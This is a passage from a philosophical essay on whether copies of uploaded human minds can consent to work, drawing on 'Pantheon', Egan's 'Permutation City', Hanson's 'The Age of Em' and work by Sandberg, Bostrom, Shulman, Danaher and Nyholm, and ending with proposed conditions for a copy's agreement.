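*Pantheon*, an animated series that Craig Silverstein created from short stories by Ken Liu, begins with a girl called Maddie getting emoji messages from her dead father, David Kim, who was a programmer at Logorhythms. According to *‘Pantheon’ Season 1, Episode 2 Recap* (Lock, 2022), David's doctors had given him four weeks to live, and he wanted a scan in which a laser would peel away his brain while transferring his mind to a computer. His wife, Ellen, said this would be suicide, but David hoped to live forever. Logorhythms later lied to Ellen, telling her that the procedure hadn't fully worked.

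Peter Waxman, a family friend at the company, eventually admits part of the truth to Ellen. The researchers had divided up David's mind, and their progress stalled. When they added the emotional parts, he became far more productive, but his memories also came back and he went looking for his family. Ellen wants the company to delete him. Julius Pope, who runs it, refuses because he regards David's mind as the company's intellectual property.

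In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg partly agrees with Ellen. He compares volunteering for a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of failure, since nobody can guarantee that the volunteer will experience anything afterwards. But he thinks a dying patient could rationally prefer the scan to certain death. On that view, David's consent to the laser scan may have been valid.

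David hoped to go on living, but that hardly amounts to agreeing to work for Logorhythms without remembering his daughter. The company has a stronger case than Ana's firm in one respect, because it scanned David destructively and ran only one copy, so on a closest-continuer view the copy may be the person who signed. But the company at first ran only part of him, and the part it left out included his memories of the family he might have wanted to live for.

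David chooses the scan in the series, but it is less clear that he does in Liu's story "The Gods Will Not Be Chained". In a scene that an actress reads on *Imaginary Worlds*, a podcast by Eric Molinsky, Waxman tells Ellen and Maddie that the company was certain David was dying "before I made the decision". He defends what came next by citing a memo in which the company's lawyers said that David's know-how belonged to Logorhythms. Who made the decision matters a great deal to whether the scan wronged David, but much less to whether the work did, because the company didn't seek his agreement to the work in either version.

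In Liu's version, David couldn't have answered anyway, because Waxman's team deliberately left out the parts of his mind that process language. They hoped to get an engineer's intuition without the person. We take a patient who sits still for an injection to be consenting only because she could have pulled her arm away or said no. David's silence can't count as consent, because the company had removed what he needed to object.

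Ellen threatens Pope with a power of attorney, but a power of attorney normally ends when the person who gave it dies, so hers has lapsed if David is dead. If he is alive, it may still be valid, but then she is using it to ask for his death. Maddie gets her father out by helping another upload, Laurie Lowell, shut down the company's systems, and he phones home that evening.

### Vinod Chanda, who never agreed

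Chanda is an engineer at Alliance Telecom, a rival company in India. His boss, Prasad, learns that Chanda has been dealing with a competitor, has him kidnapped, and orders surgeons to scan his brain while he is conscious. The uploaded Chanda keeps working with no memory of his death. The episode list for Netflix's *Pantheon* describes him as stuck in an infinite loop. Some of Prasad's earlier victims help him recover his memories, and he escapes and burns down Prasad's house with the family inside.

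David's signature greatly affects how we judge the two scans. Prasad murdered Chanda, whereas Logorhythms gave a dying man a procedure he wanted. After the scans, the difference mostly disappears. Each man works for a company that treats him as property, without the memories that would make him want to leave. If David's signature permitted this, his treatment should seem much less wrong than Chanda's, but it doesn't. Suppose one woman walks into a clinic for an operation and kidnappers bring in another. If the surgeon keeps both of them locked up afterwards, the first woman's consent to the operation doesn't excuse locking her up.

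Several governments later upload people of their own. Silverstein told Molinsky that when the writers discussed whom each country would choose, they concluded that "you need a volunteer", someone fully committed to becoming an upload. These volunteers seem to be in a much better position than Chanda, but they can't knowingly agree to their work, because their governments hide from them that it is destroying their minds. Uploads in the series have a flaw that erodes the mind, and it gets worse the more processing power they use.

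In the second season, the uploaded founder of Logorhythms goes further and plans a pandemic that will make physical life so intolerable that the survivors upload themselves. They would all ask for the procedure, but only because he had left them no tolerable alternative.

David's own death is the series' best example of a copy agreeing to a sacrifice. By then he is free and knows about the flaw. Chanda threatens to launch a missile unless David surrenders, and David uses the last of his energy redirecting it and sending the world a message that Laurie recorded. Maddie urges him to fight back, but nobody forces him to.

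Logorhythms turns out to have another copy of David. This one hasn't agreed to anything, and another David's sacrifice doesn't oblige him to make one for the company. Maddie's friend Caspian uses him, with her consent, to test a cure for the flaw. When the cure works, the company deletes him.

### The same mind that planned the work

Paul Durham has a better case for using his copies than either company, because he planned the work, believes in it and means to have his own mind do it. *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) opens with Durham's fifth copy waking in a simulated flat in Sydney in June 2045. Durham wants to study what it is like to be a copy. The first four copies complained and then ended themselves within fifteen minutes of their own time.

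The fifth remembers preparing for this. He expected panic and regret, then analysis and acceptance. Instead he finds he doesn't want to be there. He opens the emergency menu, gets a simulated parachute and pulls the release lever, which should end him. The lever comes off in his hand. In a friendly note inside the pack, Durham explains that he had doubts right up to the scan, has since got over them, and has paid someone to disable the exit.

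Durham could say that the copy has no grounds for complaint, because the plan was his own idea. The copy partly accepts this, and remembers that nobody forced or deceived him. But looking back on the decision, he notices that he took secret comfort in knowing that one version of him would stay outside with nothing to fear, and that he never really accepted what would happen to the copy. Ana took the same comfort when she planned her evening at home. The two Durhams can share every value and still disagree about the plan, because accepting it depended on not being the one inside.

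The copy also realises that he would never have gone ahead without the exit, his last resort if things turned out to be unbearable. So the consent he remembers giving was conditional on having the exit, and Durham removed it afterwards, when it no longer protected Durham himself. By the symmetry argument, Durham had no more right to do that than the copy had to lock Durham in his study.

In Egan's novel, 98 per cent of copies are of the very old or terminally ill, many of whom have spent millions trying to stay alive. Even so, 15 per cent of that group decide, usually within hours, that they can't live as copies. Copies of the young and healthy, who know they have a living body outside, have all chosen to end their existence. These numbers are fictional, but the pattern is believable, because a dying person's copy gets the survival she wanted, while the copy of a healthy volunteer like Ana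 loses the life she had.

With no way out, the fifth copy tries to negotiate. He refuses to be a guinea pig but says he might collaborate if Durham treats him as a colleague. Durham answers at once that they are equals and want the same things. This seems to be fresh consent, and the copy becomes absorbed in the experiments. But when they later disagree about what the results mean, Durham suggests pausing him. The copy realizes that Durham could go back to the scan file and start a more cooperative version. He protests that Durham has no right, and Durham reaches for the controls. The partnership was never equal, because Durham could replace the copy for disagreeing with him.

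According to SuperSummary's *Permutation City*, the novel then reveals that the subject of these experiments was the flesh-and-blood Durham all along. His memories since the scan had been suppressed, and his partner, Elizabeth, had arranged the deception so that he would experience what his copies went through. So even by an animalist's standard, the man demanding an exit was the man who had planned the experiments. If having the same mind guaranteed agreement, he would have agreed to them.

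Durham carries on with the project, knowing much more about what he is asking for. His consent is better informed than Ana's will ever be. But his next copy will still wake up inside the simulation, where Durham has just learned that he thinks differently.

### Four kinds of consent

The firm and the copy are talking past each other partly because "she consented" can mean at least four things.

*Remembered consent* is the agreement the copy remembers giving as Ana. It is excellent evidence of what Ana understood on Monday, and it may also explain why the copy feels embarrassed about refusing. But the copy can remember signing perfectly and still withdraw her consent.

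*Predicted consent* is a forecast that the copy will agree. Ana might have told the firm, "I'm very patient, they'll be fine." Durham made the same forecast five times. Even if the forecast is reliable, the firm learns only what answer to expect. A waiter who knows that a customer always has the fish can warn the kitchen, but he can't charge her for fish if she orders soup. If the firm's records show that 85 per cent of copies are happy to type, it may have a reason to start one and ask her, but it would still have to expect about 150 refusals from every 1,000 copies.

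*Hypothetical consent* is what the copy would agree to under some other conditions, such as being calm and fully informed. Doctors use something like it when they treat an unconscious stranger, because they can't ask him and most people would want to live. The firm might argue that a reasonable copy would accept 1,000 hours of typing in exchange for existing. Ronald Dworkin gave an example in the 1970s that fits Ana's case. Suppose that on Monday he would have sold you a painting for $100 because he didn't know its value, and on Tuesday he finds out that it is valuable. You can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that he would have agreed on Monday. The firm has even less reason to guess what a copy would agree to when she is awake and has just told the manager what she thinks.

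*Actual consent* is the copy's own agreement, in words or by conduct, to the treatment she will receive. This is the kind that can waive her claim. At hour 50 her actual answer is no, although the firm has her remembered consent and perhaps some forecasts.

Hypothetical consent could still help if the scan had damaged her so badly that she could never answer. Sandberg worries about emulations that wake up in something like dementia or constant distress. Such copies would be much more like Margo than like Ana's clerk. He suggests that people might write advance directives about how to treat them.

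### When a yes proves very little

A copy's yes shows that she is willing only if she would probably have said no had she been unwilling. Her yes can fail this test even if the firm doesn't forge it or force her to give it, because the firm controls what she knows and what happens to her if she refuses.

A copy who doesn't know her situation may agree to something other than what she will get. That is why the false date works on Acevedo and the rebuilt scan room works on Brandon Wan. In *Permutation City*, a rich copy called Thomas Riemann makes another copy of himself from his deathbed scan. He wants to atone for killing a woman decades earlier, so he has this second copy wake briefly and die believing he is the original Riemann. SuperSummary reports that Riemann watches the recording and decides the ritual was pointless. The dying copy remembered the killing as well as Riemann did and might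 have wanted to atone, but he didn't know he was taking part in someone else's ritual.

If a copy can't leave, we can't learn anything from its agreement, even when it is fully informed. Lumon's innies go to their desks whether they like the work or hate it, so their attendance doesn't show which. After the lever breaks, Durham's copy eats breakfast and goes for a walk only because there is nothing else to do. Agreement isn't much more informative when the only exit is deletion, since a copy may keep typing just to stay alive.

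The remaining trick is to keep starting copies until one agrees. Suppose a properly informed copy of Ana has a 5 per cent chance of saying yes each time she is started, depending on small accidents of mood and wording. If the firm makes up to 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one copy agrees is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The manager could then show the judge a genuine recording of a cheerful, fully informed clerk agreeing to the work, although the firm would very likely get such a recording even when nearly all copies would refuse.

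Durham did something worse. Egan says he re-ran each of the earlier copies hundreds of times, changing their surroundings to find some trick that would stop them from wanting to leave. Because the copies forgot each run, he could use what he learned from one to persuade them in the next.

A copy who agrees after forty-nine others have refused has still agreed. If she knows the truth and can leave, it seems condescending to tell her that their refusals make her agreement worthless. But the firm hasn't properly informed her unless it tells her about them. The other copies had her tastes and memories, so their refusals are better evidence about the job than the firm's promotional material. The firm also has to answer to those forty-nine, whom it presumably deleted because they refused.

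Software could go further and produce the willingness directly. Another of Egan's characters, David Hawthorne, wakes as a copy and can't stop feeling that only the outside world is real. His friend Kate shows him a program that will find the misgivings in his simulated brain and remove them with the smallest possible change. He calls it a do-it-yourself lobotomy and argues with her for hours, then uses it. Afterwards he is content and renames himself Peer.

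Hawthorne made this decision himself, though he felt at the time that nothing around him was real enough to matter. If Ana's firm ran the program on a copy without asking, the copy's contentment would not be evidence that she had agreed, because the firm would have produced it. If the firm did ask, the request would need at least as much care as the typing did, because the copy would be giving up the reasons she might later have for saying no.

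### Hanson's willing workers

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a world full of copies could manage without most of these tricks, because the people copied most would be those who accept life as a copy. *The Age of Em* (2016) is mainly a forecast of an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". Since a good worker can be copied cheaply, most ems descend from perhaps fewer than a thousand extremely productive people. Competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em. Ems work most of the time, and Hanson expects many of them to find their lives worthwhile.

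He also describes "spurs", copies that an em makes for a task lasting a few hours. A spur then ends or retires to a slower, cheaper life. Ems might think of a spur's end as forgetting an afternoon, as Parfit thought of the half-hour before his sleeping pill took effect. Hanson doubts they would regard it as death. Someone who found a spur's end horrifying wouldn't make spurs, and would lose work to those who did.

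This is a stronger defence than the firm's. An em who has grown up with copying knows that she may be the one who does the task, so her plan isn't really a plan for somebody else. Selecting willing people isn't wrong in itself either. Hospitals try to staff the night shift with nurses who don't mind it, and nobody thinks this makes their consent fake.

But an em's experience of spurs is misleading. An em who has made a thousand of them remembers going on with her day each time. She has no memory of the last few minutes of the spurs who ended, and if some of them changed their minds, she may never hear about it. By contrast, people with bipolar disorder who ask for treatment in advance often remember being in the hospital.

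Low wages are also a problem. An em who earns just enough to pay for her own hardware can't easily resign, because she will stop running when the money is gone. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy humble workaholics with little personal life, and why they wouldn't threaten ems with pain or death. Hanson can reply that enthusiastic workers tend to work better than frightened ones. That is a reason to expect decent treatment in jobs that need enthusiasm, but much less of a reason to expect it in routine work such as typing invoices.

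Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss both artificial minds and emulations in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They hold that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. But they don't think informed consent reliably protects such minds, even those as capable as a human adult. Someone could engineer the consent, or one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass because the market rewards compliance.

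An employer that offers terrible conditions usually runs out of people who will put up with them, and has to improve the job. If it can copy its workers, it only needs to find one person who will accept anything. Each of her copies may consent, and the terms of work may still end up far worse than most people would tolerate.

### Safeguards that others have proposed

Sandberg proposes that we assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it came from, and treat it accordingly. If it turns out to have no experience, we will have taken unnecessary care, which is a less serious mistake than mistreating an emulation that does have experience. He also points out that emulations are vulnerable, because anyone with access to the computer can change or erase one, or make an illicit copy without its knowledge.

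A firm can make some of this less final by pausing a distressed emulation, which stops its experience and stores its state without necessarily ending its life. Sandberg asks whether the stored emulation then has a right to be run again, since never running it would amount to deleting it. The Durham in the simulated flat feared this outcome.

Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend that developers store enough information to reconstruct today's most advanced AI systems, so that people could later revive them and improve their existence if that turned out to be owed. Doing the same for Ana's copies would at least make their deletion at hour 1,000 reversible, but a promise to store them is worth little unless someone intends to run them again.

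In *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm consider a more modest technology: partial imitations of real people, such as a chatbot trained on a professor's writing. They argue that creating and using such a duplicate is permissible under five conditions. There must be informed consent to both its creation and its continuing use, and it must do at least some good. People who deal with the duplicate must know what it is, the risks of harm must be kept suitably low, and the situation must not require the real person's presence.

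Under the first condition, agreeing to be copied doesn't settle how the copy may be used. This condition would have helped Simon Jarrett, but like the laws on digital replicas, it protects only the person imitated. For Ana's copies, the firm would need her permission to use her scan and each copy's permission to use that copy's time, and neither Ana nor a copy could give permission for the other.

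### Terms for a copy's agreement

These cases suggest five conditions, each of which deals with a different way for an apparent agreement to fail.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh consent from each copy at start-up | The user relies on what the original agreed to, or on a forecast | Durham's fifth copy wakes and finds that he disagrees with his own plan |
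| True information, including earlier refusals | The copy agrees to a situation she isn't in | Governments in *Pantheon* hide the flaw from their uploads |
| A working exit that doesn't require deletion | Willing and unwilling copies behave alike | Lumon's innies go to their desks either way |
| A limit on number | One compliant person supplies a whole workforce, or the user restarts a copy until she agrees | The underclass that Bostrom and Shulman fear |
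| A limit on duration, with a new request at the end | An early yes stands in for later experience | Acevedo's copies revolt after a few hundred hours of menial work |

The firm must not control the exit. In *Permutation City*, international software standards require every copy to have one, but Durham gets round them by hiring someone to alter the program. An independent body could hold the controls instead, much as an independent advocate protects the interests of a living organ donor. The exit should also let a copy either end its existence, as Durham's copy wanted to, or stop working and go on existing, as Ana's wants to.

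Limiting the number of copies can make sense even if every copy really does agree, because copies share their mistakes. In an ordinary office of ten clerks, someone is likely to notice a bad clause in the contract, but if Ana missed it on Monday, all ten of her copies missed it. The limit also keeps refusals manageable, because a firm that starts 10,000 copies may not be able to look after those who say no.

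A time limit deals with Mill's complaint about people binding themselves to something before they have any experience of it. At hour 1 a copy can only guess what the work will be like, but by hour 50 she knows. If the firm had asked her for 50 hours of work and then asked again, it would not have treated her refusal as a breach of contract.

Each of these conditions does little without the others. A copy who has an exit won't use it if she thinks it is 2033 and all is well. Telling her the truth doesn't help if she can't act on it. Asking for her consent every morning means little if the firm restarts her from the file whenever she says no.

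To meet these terms, the firm would have had to tell each copy, when it started her on Tuesday, that she is one of ten, that the woman who went home has the fee, and that she doesn't have to do the work. Some copies might still have agreed, perhaps for a share of the money or a few years of leisure afterwards. The others would have gone on running without typing any invoices. The firm would have to pay for that, and Ana's fee was presumably set on the assumption that it wouldn't have to. It could save money by storing the copies who refused, if they agreed to it, but it would then need a date for restarting them and someone outside the firm to make sure it did.
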